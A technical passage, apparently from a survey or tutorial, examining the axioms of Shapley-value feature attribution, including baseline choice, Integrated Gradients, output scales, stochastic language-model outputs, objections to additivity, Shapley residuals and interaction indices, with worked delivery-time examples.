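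Continuous measurements cause a further problem if the analyst estimates conditional expectations directly from the data. When none of a patient's values appears in any other record, learning any one of them identifies the patient. The first feature in each order then receives the whole difference between the prediction and the average, so all ten features get equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data equalized the attributions in this way, even for features as different in the model as body mass index and sex. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

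### What the dummy axiom should protect

There is a reasonable defence of giving attribution to a feature the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues describe a debate over "indirect influence", in which Adler and colleagues represent the view that a feature matters if it carries information about the features the model uses. The classic example is redlining, the denial of services to certain neighbourhoods. A lender's model might use an applicant's postcode but not their race. If race helps to predict postcode, conditional expectations can give race a nonzero attribution, which an auditor looking for indirect discrimination would want to see.

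Sundararajan and Najmi consider a different audit, in which a rule forbids a model to use a certain feature and the model complies. If that feature receives a non-zero attribution, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model breaks the rule. Merrick and Taly likewise regard credit for an unused feature as a paradox.

Both sides can accept the dummy axiom while disagreeing about which features it should assign zero. Applied to $f$, it assigns zero to a feature that the model does not use. Applied to the conditional game, it assigns zero to a feature that adds no information about the output, whatever else is known. A single attribution cannot serve both purposes. If race has a non-zero attribution under conditional expectations, the auditor still has to inspect the model to determine whether it uses race directly.

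Each choice also has a drawback. For $d$ features, the conditional rule requires a distribution of absent features for each of the $2^d$ coalitions, so the analyst needs a model of the data in addition to the model being explained. Filling in absent features without regard to the present ones avoids this work but can produce impossible inputs. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, changing it alone creates an input that never appeared in training. Researchers disagree about which to use. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the second approach for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues prefer conditional expectations for risk management.

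A method's name can leave its value function unclear. TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for tree models, has a version that estimates conditional expectations from the training cases in each leaf. Kumar and colleagues point out that a tree holds no information about features it doesn't use, so this version gives those features no indirect credit. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that the algorithm assumes "the distribution generated by the tree", which can differ from the distribution of the data.

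### A uniqueness theorem for models with a baseline

The baseline rule makes it easier to state axioms about $f$, because dummies and sums in $f$ carry over to $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting method Baseline Shapley and look for axioms on $f$ that uniquely determine it.

Efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry do not determine a unique attribution method when features are continuous. Baseline Shapley uses the model's output only at inputs where every feature has either its actual value or its baseline value. A continuous model also has outputs at the inputs between these, and infinitely many methods that use those outputs satisfy the same four axioms, though two further axioms narrow the choice of method.

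- *Affine scale invariance.* Changing a feature's units or zero point leaves its attribution unchanged, provided that the model is rewritten to match. Temperature receives the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit.
- *Demand monotonicity.* If $f$ never falls when feature $i$ rises, then raising $x_i$ with everything else fixed never lowers feature $i$'s attribution.

For any given baseline, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies all six axioms and some technical conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi's final statement of the result omits efficiency, but the theorem they build on includes it. Efficiency is necessary because doubling every Baseline Shapley attribution would give a different method that satisfies the other five axioms.

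That theorem comes from Friedman and Moulin's work on cost sharing. In their setting, each player demands a non-negative amount of some service, the baseline is zero, and the total cost never falls when demand rises. Most models don't meet these conditions, so Sundararajan and Najmi convert them in two steps.

1. Shift each feature so that its baseline is zero, and reverse the direction of any feature whose value lies below its baseline. By affine scale invariance, this changes no attribution.
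2. Write the model as the difference between two functions that never fall when a feature rises. By linearity, its attributions are the differences between theirs.

For example, $f=x-y$ falls as $y$ rises, but it equals $2x$ minus $x+y$, and neither of these falls as $x$ or $y$ rises. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), $2x$ receives attributions of (2, 0) and $x+y$ receives (1, 1), so subtracting gives (1, −1) for $f$. The second step requires the model's slopes to be bounded. The proof therefore does not cover decision trees, whose output jumps at each split, although one can still calculate Baseline Shapley for a tree.

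An appendix to the preprint shows that using Shapley values inside a method does not guarantee that the attributions for the whole model satisfy the axioms. Deep SHAP computes Shapley values one layer of a neural network at a time. For $f=x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each feature should receive 1/3. Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, although the function is the same. The appendix also contains the fixed-order counterexample to SHAP's uniqueness theorem.

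The theorem does not determine which baseline to use. The wet rush-hour trip takes 12 minutes longer than a dry, quiet trip, and with that baseline 7 of those minutes are attributed to rain and 5 to rush hour. It takes 8 minutes longer than a wet, quiet trip, and with that baseline all 8 are attributed to rush hour and none to rain.

Sundararajan and Najmi see this freedom as useful. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age an attribution of zero and leaves the attribution to features the applicant can change. They acknowledge that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes effort and that there may be no compelling choice, in which case an analyst can average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the data.

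That average again depends on how the analyst draws the baselines. Suppose $f=x_1x_2$, and the data contain (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often. If the analyst draws whole records, each feature receives 0.25 at the input (1, 1). If they draw the two values separately, half of the baselines are combinations that never occur, and each feature receives 0.375.

### Integrated Gradients

One of the methods that use the outputs in between is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced for neural networks in 2017. It moves from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ in a straight line, changing all features at once, and credits each feature with the part of the change due to the model's slope in that feature:

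$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

It satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry as conditions on $f$, and is also affine scale invariant. Yet it gives different attributions from Baseline Shapley even for the simple model $f=xy^2$, explained at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

For Baseline Shapley, each feature alone produces 0 and the two together produce 1, so each receives 1/2. For Integrated Gradients, both features equal $\alpha$ at each point on the line, so the slope is $y^2=\alpha^2$ in $x$ and $2xy=2\alpha^2$ in $y$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/3 to $x$ and 2/3 to $y$.

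The two features are interchangeable in the baseline game $v$, so symmetry and efficiency require equal shares. If symmetry is instead a condition on $f$, it doesn't apply here, because the model squares $y$ but not $x$.

Integrated Gradients is also a limit of Shapley values in games with more players. In these games, the change in each feature is divided into $m$ equal steps, each step is a player, and a feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. For $f=xy^2$, the share of $x$ is $1/3+1/(6m)$, which is 1/2 with one step, 0.35 with ten, and approaches 1/3 as $m$ grows. The choice of players can therefore matter as much as the rule for absent features.

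The difference can be awkward when features have only two possible values. If we rewrite the delivery model as $10+4A+2B+6AB^2$, its predictions for real trips stay the same, because $B$ is always 0 or 1. Baseline Shapley still gives 7 minutes to rain and 5 to rush hour. Integrated Gradients gave the same figures for the original formula but now gives 6 to each, because its path passes through values of $B$ between 0 and 1, where the two formulas differ.

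Demand monotonicity separates the two methods. Let $f$ be the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $x_2=1$ and a baseline of zero. At $x_1=0.5$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ the full output of 0.5. At $x_1=5$, it gives the full output of 1 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$, so raising $x_1$ has lowered its attribution. Baseline Shapley gives $x_1$ 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 as the Baseline Shapley attributions at (5, 1), but their own definition gives 0.5 to each feature.)

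Baseline Shapley fails the proportionality axiom, which requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features. The output of $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5, 1) is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, the required ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity among the six axioms, only Integrated Gradients satisfies them, again subject to technical conditions. Sarpong and Commey report that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave three more characterisations of Integrated Gradients in 2025. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients therefore each have a uniqueness theorem, and the choice between them depends on which extra axiom suits the problem. For images, Sundararajan and Najmi note that Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from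 a black baseline through dimmer copies of the picture, whereas Baseline Shapley creates less realistic mixtures of black and original pixels. But Integrated Gradients needs gradients, so it does not work for tree ensembles.

### The scale of the output

An analyst also has to decide which output to explain. Many classifiers calculate log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and then convert them to a probability $p$ and perhaps to a yes or no. Suppose a model estimates whether a delivery will arrive late, with log-odds of $-2+3A+B$, where $A$ is 1 if it is raining, $B$ is 1 during rush hour, and each is 0 otherwise. For a delivery in rush-hour rain, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the attributions are as follows.

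| Output | Base value | Rain | Rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Late or not, with a threshold of 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rain's attribution is three times as large as rush hour's on the log-odds scale and about four times as large on the probability scale. For the final decision, rush hour is a dummy feature, because with this baseline it never moves the probability across 50%. The attributions in all three rows satisfy the Shapley axioms. By linearity, converting a model's output from minutes to seconds multiplies every attribution by 60. No axiom relates log-odds attributions to probability attributions, because the conversion between the two scales is nonlinear.

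The scale can have larger effects when absent features are averaged over data. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compare the three kinds of output in models with two independent, normally distributed features. They find that a feature's attribution can be positive on one scale and negative on another, and that the most important feature can also change.

Part of the reason is that learning a feature's value reduces uncertainty, which affects the average probability but not the average log-odds. Suppose the log-odds are $2+X$, where $X$ is equally likely to be −3, 0 or 3. When $X$ is 0, its attribution on the log-odds scale is zero, because 0 is its average. On the probability scale, its attribution is 0.17, because the probability is 0.88 and the average probability is 0.71.

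The choice between explaining log-odds and explaining probability matters less when there is a single baseline and the features' effects on the log-odds are additive. A feature that raises the log-odds also raises the probability in every coalition, so its attribution cannot become negative. If two features both raise the log-odds, the one with the larger effect still ranks at least as high.

The right output scale depends on how the model is used. In Kumar and Chandran's example, a bank needs probabilities to estimate its default rate but a yes-or-no decision to process an application. Attributions for the decision jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on opposite sides of it can receive very different explanations.

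### When the output is random

A language model usually samples its answer, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs and $v(S)$ is not a fixed number. *llmSHAP* treats parts of a prompt as the features and examines which axioms still hold in this setting. Its experiments score each answer by its similarity to the answer for the full prompt, and this choice of score also helps define the game.

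| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula with a new answer for every comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley formula with one stored answer per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley formula within a sliding window of neighbouring features | No | No | Yes |
| Removing one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails when the model generates a new answer each time a coalition is scored. Each intermediate coalition enters the sum of the attributions once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two scores no longer cancel. Suppose the empty prompt scores 0.2, B alone 0.4 and the full prompt 1. A alone scores 0.6 when the analyst calculates A's attribution but 0.5 when they calculate B's. A then receives 0.5 and B receives 0.35, a total of 0.85, although the full prompt scores only 0.8 more than the empty one. Storing one answer per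 coalition and reusing it restores efficiency.

The guarantees for symmetry and dummy are weaker than they appear in the table. *llmSHAP* describes them as holding "if observed", which for dummy means that a feature receives zero if its contributions in the sampled scores are all zero. A phrase that has no effect on the model will rarely meet this condition, because the scores with and without it differ by chance. Its attribution averages zero over many runs but is usually not zero in a single run.

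Storing answers doesn't solve this problem, because it only defines the game by one set of random scores. *llmSHAP* acknowledges that the result may make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces the noise, and storing those averages would also preserve efficiency.

The paper sets linearity aside because it never combines games. But the other three axioms do not uniquely determine the Shapley formula without linearity or a substitute such as strong monotonicity. The paper's experiment does not establish uniqueness either. It used GPT-4.1-mini to suggest diagnoses from lists of symptoms and measured how closely methods that need less computation matched the Shapley formula with new answers. The version with stored answers matched most consistently, but the Shapley values used for comparison were themselves random.

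### Reporting the choices

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey classifies attribution methods by five choices: the value function, the reference point, the path from reference to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and any rule for passing credit back through a network. They consider a Shapley value underdetermined if its author doesn't state the value function. In their view, dependence on a baseline is a fault only when the author fails to name the baseline or presents the attributions as the only correct ones.

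The survey proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Reporting three of the items would resolve most of the ambiguities above: the exact output being explained, the baseline or reference distribution, and the value function. Others cover what counts as a feature, the path or sampling method, the axioms satisfied, and the number of samples and random seeds. In one of the survey's examples, a credit model with 14 features, the output is the probability of default and the reference is 1,000 training records. The example also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. The checklist is not an agreed standard, and it does not specify which game an analyst should choose.

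When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that they explain the same output with the same features, then comparing value functions and baselines, and then measuring approximation error. Their further claim that a disagreement between methods that make different choices "reflects the choices, not the model" is too strong. With the same baseline, Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients always agree on a model that is a sum of single-feature functions, so if exact calculations give different attributions, as they do for $xy^2$, the model must contain an interaction.

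## What efficiency and additivity do to interactions

Once an analyst has chosen the output, the baseline and the value function, efficiency requires the attributions for single features to add up to the prediction minus the base value. They therefore have to include every joint effect, which the Shapley value splits equally among the features involved. A reader who sees only the delivery model's attributions, 7 and 5, can't tell that 6 of the 12 minutes depended on rain and rush hour together.

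### Different models, same attributions

In each of the three delivery models below, a wet rush hour adds 12 minutes and each feature receives 6.

| Model | Rain alone | Rush hour alone | Both | Attributions | Minutes saved by removing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| Either enough | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 0 |

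The last column shows how much time a company would save by moving a wet rush-hour delivery to a wet but quiet time. The saving is 6 minutes, 12 minutes or nothing, depending on the model, and the attribution of 6 matches only the first. As *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out, individual Shapley values do not reveal synergies or redundancies among features.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes choosing a sharing rule as choosing how to summarise $2^d$ coalition values in $d$ numbers. No such summary can keep everything, and the axioms determine what it discards. In this example, rain and rush hour are interchangeable in each model, so symmetry and efficiency require 6 and 6 even without additivity. A rule without efficiency could instead assign each feature the time saved by removing it, which would distinguish the three models. But it would give the "both needed"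 model the same values as one in which each feature always adds 12 minutes and the two together add 24.

### A product of features

Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that multiplies its features, $f(x)=\prod_{j=1}^{d}x_j$. Because the features are independent and each has mean zero, the expected output is zero whenever any feature is unknown. So $v(S)=0$ for every coalition except the full one, which is worth $f(x)$. The game's only dividend belongs to the full coalition and is split equally, so each feature receives $f(x)/d$ whatever its value.

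When the two features are 10 and 2, the output is 20 and each feature receives an attribution of 10. But raising the first feature by 1 adds 2 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 10. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values for models like this are uninformative to someone who wants to know which changes would move the prediction most.

Equal shares make sense in some respects, since setting either feature to its average removes the whole output and doubling either one doubles it. But each of these changes moves the output by 20, not by the 10 attributed to each feature. The shares are also equal only because both averages are zero. If both features average 1, the same model at the same input gives attributions of 13.5 and 5.5, because each feature now has some effect by itself.

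Giving up the additivity axiom would not change the result for the product, although Kumar and colleagues discuss it under the heading "Additivity constraints". The features are interchangeable in the game, so efficiency and symmetry are again enough to determine the result. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) calls the equal split of an interaction "less informative" and instead divides the interaction more finely, using the many small steps that lead to Integrated Gradients. For a plain product measured from zero, this still gives every feature $f(x)/d$.

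### Whether the figures have to add up

*Beyond Shapley Values* nevertheless treats efficiency as the critical axiom for explanation, because it connects the attributions to the quantity the analyst wants to explain. The paper finds little theoretical justification in the full set of Shapley axioms, and suggests that people adopted SHAP mainly because it decomposes a prediction. On this view, analysts with a good reason to split joint effects unequally may do so.

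*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that forcing importances to add up may be undesirable when features are correlated or interact. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that efficiency is often regarded as redundant when only the ranking of the players matters, and cite experiments in which rules without it often did better in practical tasks.

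A bank that has to explain every point of a credit score needs attributions that add up to the score. They can still add up if joint effects get their own attributions, as in the interaction indices in the next section.

### The case for additivity

One argument for additivity concerns ensembles, which are models that average the outputs of several smaller models. By linearity, an ensemble's attributions are the average of its members' attributions if every member has the same players and the same rule for absent features. Li and colleagues want to do without linearity, but they call the ability to split the calculation in this way its "inarguable merit".

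Additivity is convenient, but an explanation of a composite model need not be a sum or average of the explanations of its parts. For example, averaging the "both needed" and "either enough" models produces the "each adds 6" model, which has no interaction. The statements "both are needed" and "either is enough" cannot be averaged to give "each adds 6 minutes regardless of the other". The attributions average correctly only because they already omit the difference between the first two models.

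Another argument for additivity comes from linear models. When the features are independent, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from its mean, which is the amount it adds to every coalition. Kumar and colleagues compare this with an equal split among the features that are not dummies, which satisfies every axiom except additivity. That rule would give a feature with a coefficient of 100 the same attribution as one with a coefficient of 0.01. They conclude that additivity seems necessary for attributions to provide any meaningful information about an additive model.

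A weaker condition, which Li and colleagues call consistency, is enough. It differs from SHAP's property of the same name. It requires that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receive exactly that amount, and that including this player not change the other players' shares. They prove that the egalitarian least core satisfies consistency, efficiency and symmetry, but is not linear. This rule selects the most equal of the divisions that leave no coalition far short of what it could obtain by itself.

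On Monday, employee A must receive at least 4 of the 12 and employee B at least 2, so the rule gives them 6 each, the most equal division. On Tuesday, neither affects the other, so they receive exactly 1 and 3. When the rule is applied to both days combined, they receive 8 each, although their separate shares add up to 7 and 9. A rule can therefore preserve the coefficients of linear models without satisfying additivity.

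Li and colleagues also show that adding Shapley values can produce a poor ranking. They score a ranking by adding players in order, from the highest Shapley value to the lowest, and summing the values of the coalitions formed along the way, so a good ranking reaches valuable coalitions early. In one four-player game, the Shapley ranking is 4, 3, 2, 1, and in another it is 1, 2, 3, 4. Each is the best possible ranking for its game. In the sum of the two games, the Shapley ranking is 1, 4, 3, 2, which is the worst of the 24 possible rankings.

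One objection to linearity is that it gives too many different games the same attributions. Raising the value of each single feature by 6 minutes, while leaving the pair at 12, turns the "both needed" model into the "each adds 6" model without changing the attributions. Because the rule is linear, the same change leaves the attributions unchanged in every two-feature game. With 20 features, there are 1,048,555 independent changes of this kind. This is a good reason not to use Shapley values to choose which features to include. It is a weaker objection to using them to divide a total, because a division doesn't have to identify the best order for adding features.

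### Luce and Raiffa's objection

In 1957, the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that additivity was "not nearly so innocent as the other two" Shapley axioms. They objected that people who take part in two games at once may not play them separately. If the two games are voting in Congress and voting in its committees, additivity assumes that power in one doesn't affect power in the other, which they thought unrealistic.

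They illustrated the problem with two three-player games, $v$ and $w$, in which nobody earns anything alone.

| Coalition | $v$ | $w$ | $v+w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |

In either game by itself, players 1 and 3 have no reason to form a coalition. In the combined game they still earn nothing together, but they can also keep player 2 from earning anything, so an arbitrator might reasonably award each player 2/3. Treating players 1 and 3 as one party that splits the 2 units equally with player 2 gives the Shapley value instead. But Luce and Raiffa construct a further game in which the same reasoning gives 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2, while the Shapley value is 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3. They had no alternative and said they would use the Shapley value themselves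 if asked to arbitrate.

Most of this objection does not apply to models, because it depends on threats and alliances, which features do not make. When a model adds the outputs of two smaller models, the total is the sum of two separate calculations. Additivity has a narrower weakness here, because many models combine their parts in other ways. An insurer might multiply an expected number of claims by an expected cost per claim, and additivity does not constrain how the attributions for the product relate to those for the two factors.

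### Replacing additivity with strong monotonicity

A defender of the Shapley value can also drop additivity as a premise, because Young's theorem derives it from efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) takes this route, listing linearity as a further property of the Shapley value. (It treats symmetry the same way, and so repeats the gap in the SHAP theorem.)

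Luce and Raiffa's example tests how much this helps. In $v+w$, player 1 adds 1 when joining player 2 or both of the others, and otherwise adds nothing. Player 1 makes the same contributions in $w$, where player 3 is a dummy and players 1 and 2 share 1 equally. Strong monotonicity therefore requires player 1 to receive 1/2 in the combined game too. The same comparison with $v$ gives 1/2 to player 3, which leaves 1 for player 2. So the new premise also rules out 2/3 each, and anyone who thought that division fair has to reject strong monotonicity as well.

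For models, the corresponding question is how to divide a joint effect. In the original delivery model, rain alone adds 4 minutes, rush hour alone adds 2, and their joint effect is another 6. Someone might divide those 6 minutes in proportion to what each feature adds alone, which gives attributions of 8 for rain and 4 for rush hour. Suppose that in a new version of the model, rush hour alone adds 4 minutes and the joint effect stays at 6. The proportional rule now gives each feature 7. Rain's attribution has fallen by a minute, although rain still adds 4 minutes outside rush hour and 10 during it.

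Strong monotonicity forbids this, but only by assuming that rush hour's effect on its own is irrelevant to rain's share. That assumption is easier to examine than additivity because it concerns one feature's role in two versions of a model, but it still needs a defence. Replacing additivity with strong monotonicity also still gives the three models equal attributions, because Young's theorem keeps the efficiency and symmetry axioms that make them equal.

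### Shapley residuals

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) keeps the Shapley value but adds a measure of what it leaves out. In one example, a model admits applicants if their score, $f=g+d-2gd$, is above zero. Gender $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for women, and department $d$ is 1 or −1. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0, so the model rejects her, whereas a man would score 2 and get in. If gender and department are independent and average zero, her gender contributes 1 alone and −1 once the department is known, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero.

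The residual measures how far a feature is from adding the same amount to every coalition. It builds on earlier work. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017) splits a game into one component game for each player. The components sum to the original game, and a player's Shapley value is the full coalition's value in that player's component.

To find rain's component, picture each coalition as a point, with a step between two points wherever one feature joins. The component should change by rain's contribution whenever rain joins, and stay the same whenever another feature joins. This is possible only if rain contributes the same amount everywhere. Otherwise, the method finds the component $v_i$ that comes closest by least squares, and the residual $r_i$ is the remaining error at each step:

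$$v_i=\arg\min_{x:\,x(\emptyset)=0}\lVert\nabla x-\nabla_i v\rVert^2,\qquad r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i.$$

Here $\nabla x$ lists the changes in $x$ over all the steps, and $\nabla_i v$ lists the changes in $v$ where $i$ joins, with zeros elsewhere.

In the "both needed" model, the targets for rain add up to 0 if rain joins first but to 12 if rush hour joins first, although both routes end at the same coalition. The best fit adds up to 6 by either route.

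| Step | Target | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain joins the empty coalition | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Rush hour then joins rain | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Rush hour joins the empty coalition | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Rain then joins rush hour | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The component ends at 6, which is rain's Shapley value. The residual's size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is also 6 here. In the "each adds 6" model, the residual is zero. With two features, the norm is always half the absolute value of the pair's dividend, so it is 3 in the original delivery model. The residual in the "either enough" model also has a norm of 6, but its four errors have the opposite signs. A nonzero norm therefore indicates an interaction, but not whether the features reinforce or replace each other.

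Residuals can also show which features interact. Kumar and colleagues compare $x_1+x_2+x_3$ with $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent and average zero. All the Shapley values are 1 in both models. In the second model, the residual of $x_1$ is zero, while those of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are nonzero but sum to zero, which means that these two features interact only with each other.

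One test on real data used 20,560 records of whether an office was occupied. The model was a small decision tree trained on two features, light and hour, and Shapley values and residuals were calculated for 1,000 test cases. In one cluster of cases, light had an attribution close to zero but a large residual. For one of these cases, the average prediction was a 24% chance that the office was occupied. Knowing only the light level raised this to 40%, knowing only the hour raised it to 25%, and knowing both lowered it to 1%. Light contributed +16 percentage points by itself and −24 once the hour was known. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, −4 points, which makes light look unimportant, but the residual has a norm of 20 points.

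Under conditional expectations, a large residual can come from correlated data as well as from an interaction in the model. For $f=x_1+3x_2$ at (1, 1), with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.5, the Shapley values are 1.5 and 2.5 and each residual has a norm of 1, although the model is linear. Calculating the residuals exactly requires the value of every coalition, which limits the calculation to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that practitioners may find residuals as hard to interpret as Shapley values.

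## Interaction indices and their axioms

An interaction index assigns numbers to groups of features as well as to single features. For the delivery model, it can assign 4 minutes to rain, 2 to rush hour and 6 to the pair. These are the dividends of the game, so they add up to 12 and describe it completely. But a complete description of a game with 20 features takes 1,048,575 numbers, so analysts usually set a maximum group size, called the order of the explanation. An order of 2 allows single features and pairs. Any joint effect of three or more features must then be assigned to smaller groups, and the main indices differ in how they distribute it.

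### The interaction of a pair

The first axioms for such indices came in 1999 from Grabisch and Roubens, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. They wanted to measure the interaction between players, which Shapley values do not show. For two players $i$ and $j$, take a coalition $T$ that contains neither of them and calculate the discrete derivative

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T).$$

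The derivative is the amount by which $j$'s presence changes $i$'s marginal contribution. Rain adds 4 minutes alone and 10 in rush hour, so the derivative is 6. A positive derivative means the two features reinforce each other, and a negative one means they overlap.

With a third feature, the derivative can depend on $T$. Suppose rain and rush hour reinforce each other by 6 minutes on a clear road but by 1 minute during roadworks. Gevaert and Saeys write the derivative as a sum of dividends, one for each coalition made up of $i$, $j$ and any members of $T$. The pair's own dividend is therefore 6, and the dividend of all three features is −5. An index that gives the pair one number must average the 6 and the 1 in some way.

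For a group $S$ of any size, the derivative is

$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

### Four axioms that leave a choice

The Shapley axioms extend to groups as follows.

- *Linearity.* The numbers for a sum of games are the sums of the numbers, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its numbers too.
- *Symmetry.* If two features are interchangeable, replacing one with the other in a group leaves the group's number unchanged.
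- *Dummy.* If a feature never changes $v$, every group that contains it receives zero.
- *Efficiency.* The numbers for all groups up to the chosen order sum to $v(N)$.

Only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms at order 1, but infinitely many indices satisfy them at order 2. One gives every feature its Shapley value and every pair zero, so rain receives 7, rush hour 5 and the pair 0. Another gives rain 4, rush hour 2 and the pair 6.

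Grabisch and Roubens prove that, under linearity, dummy and symmetry, a group's number must be a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the number of players and the sizes of $S$ and $T$. (Their dummy axiom is slightly broader, and also covers a player who adds the same amount to every coalition.) These axioms don't fix the values of the weights, and Marichal and Roubens chose another set in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) introduced *shapiq* for research on interactions, and the software computes 18 indices and related concepts.

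A game with four features illustrates the differences. Its value $v$ is 1 when all four are present and 0 otherwise, as if a delivery were late only when rain, rush hour, roadworks and a football match coincide. The only nonzero dividend belongs to the full group, but an explanation of order 2 assigns values only to single features and pairs. Symmetry requires the same value $s$ for all four features and the same value $p$ for all six pairs, and efficiency requires $4s+6p=1$. This equation has infinitely many solutions, so choosing one requires a further condition.

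### Recursion instead of efficiency

Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom. For a pair of features $i$ and $j$, it requires the interaction to equal $i$'s Shapley value when $j$ is always present minus $i$'s Shapley value when $j$ is always absent. In the four-feature game, if roadworks are always present, the other three features share the 1 equally, so rain receives 1/3. If roadworks are always absent, rain receives 0, so the interaction of rain and roadworks is 1/3.

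Only one index satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and recursion and also gives single features their Shapley values. This is the Shapley interaction index,

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T).$$

For a pair in the four-feature game, the derivative is 1 when $T$ contains both other features and 0 otherwise. The weight of that coalition is $2!\,0!/3!=1/3$, which agrees with the recursive calculation.

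This index doesn't satisfy efficiency. The Shapley values of the single features already sum to the whole payoff, so adding the interactions changes the total. In the four-feature game, the features sum to 1 and the pairs to 2, for a total of 3 instead of 1. In the delivery example, the two features get 7 and 5 minutes and their interaction gets 6, for a total of 18 minutes instead of 12. Each interaction still has a clear meaning as a change in one feature's share, but a reader can't treat the numbers as parts of the prediction.

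In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) raise further objections using majority games. In a game worth 1 when at least two of three features are present, every pair has an interaction of zero, which they find unexpected because the game needs exactly two features. But the zero is the average of two opposite effects. The pair's derivative is 1 when the third feature is absent, because both members are necessary, and −1 when it is present, because either member is enough. Their evidence from larger majority games is harder to answer. As features are added, the sum of the index over all groups keeps changing sign and grows in magnitude without limit, although the game is never worth more than 1.

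### Restoring the total

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, keep the Shapley interaction index for groups of the maximum size and correct the numbers for smaller groups so that everything adds up. They call the results n-Shapley values, where n is the order. Since $n$ already stands for the number of features, the order is $k$ in this formula:

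$$\Phi^k_S=\begin{cases}I(S) & \text{if } |S|=k,\\[4pt] \Phi^{k-1}_S+B_{k-|S|}\displaystyle\sum_{\substack{K\subseteq N\setminus S\\ |K|=k-|S|}} I(S\cup K) & \text{if } |S|<k.\end{cases}$$

The correction factors are the Bernoulli numbers, a fixed sequence that begins $B_1=-1/2$, $B_2=1/6$, $B_3=0$. At order 2, each feature receives its Shapley value minus half the sum of its interactions with the other features. Lundberg and colleagues had already used this version for tree models. In the delivery example, rain's value falls from 7 to 4 and rush hour's from 5 to 2. In the four-feature game, each pair's interaction stays at 1/3. Each feature belongs to three pairs, so it receives 1/4 − (1/2)(3 × 1/3) = −1/4. The six pairs add up to 2 and the four features to −1, which gives a total of 1.

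According to Muschalik and colleagues, these are the only efficient interactions that match the Shapley interaction index at the highest order. At order 2, this follows from the four axioms. Once the values for pairs are fixed, efficiency and symmetry determine the values for single features in every unanimity game, and linearity extends the result to all games. At order 3, the same argument fixes the values for triples but leaves open how the rest is divided between single features and pairs, so uniqueness also depends on the recursive formula.

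### Sending joint effects to the largest groups

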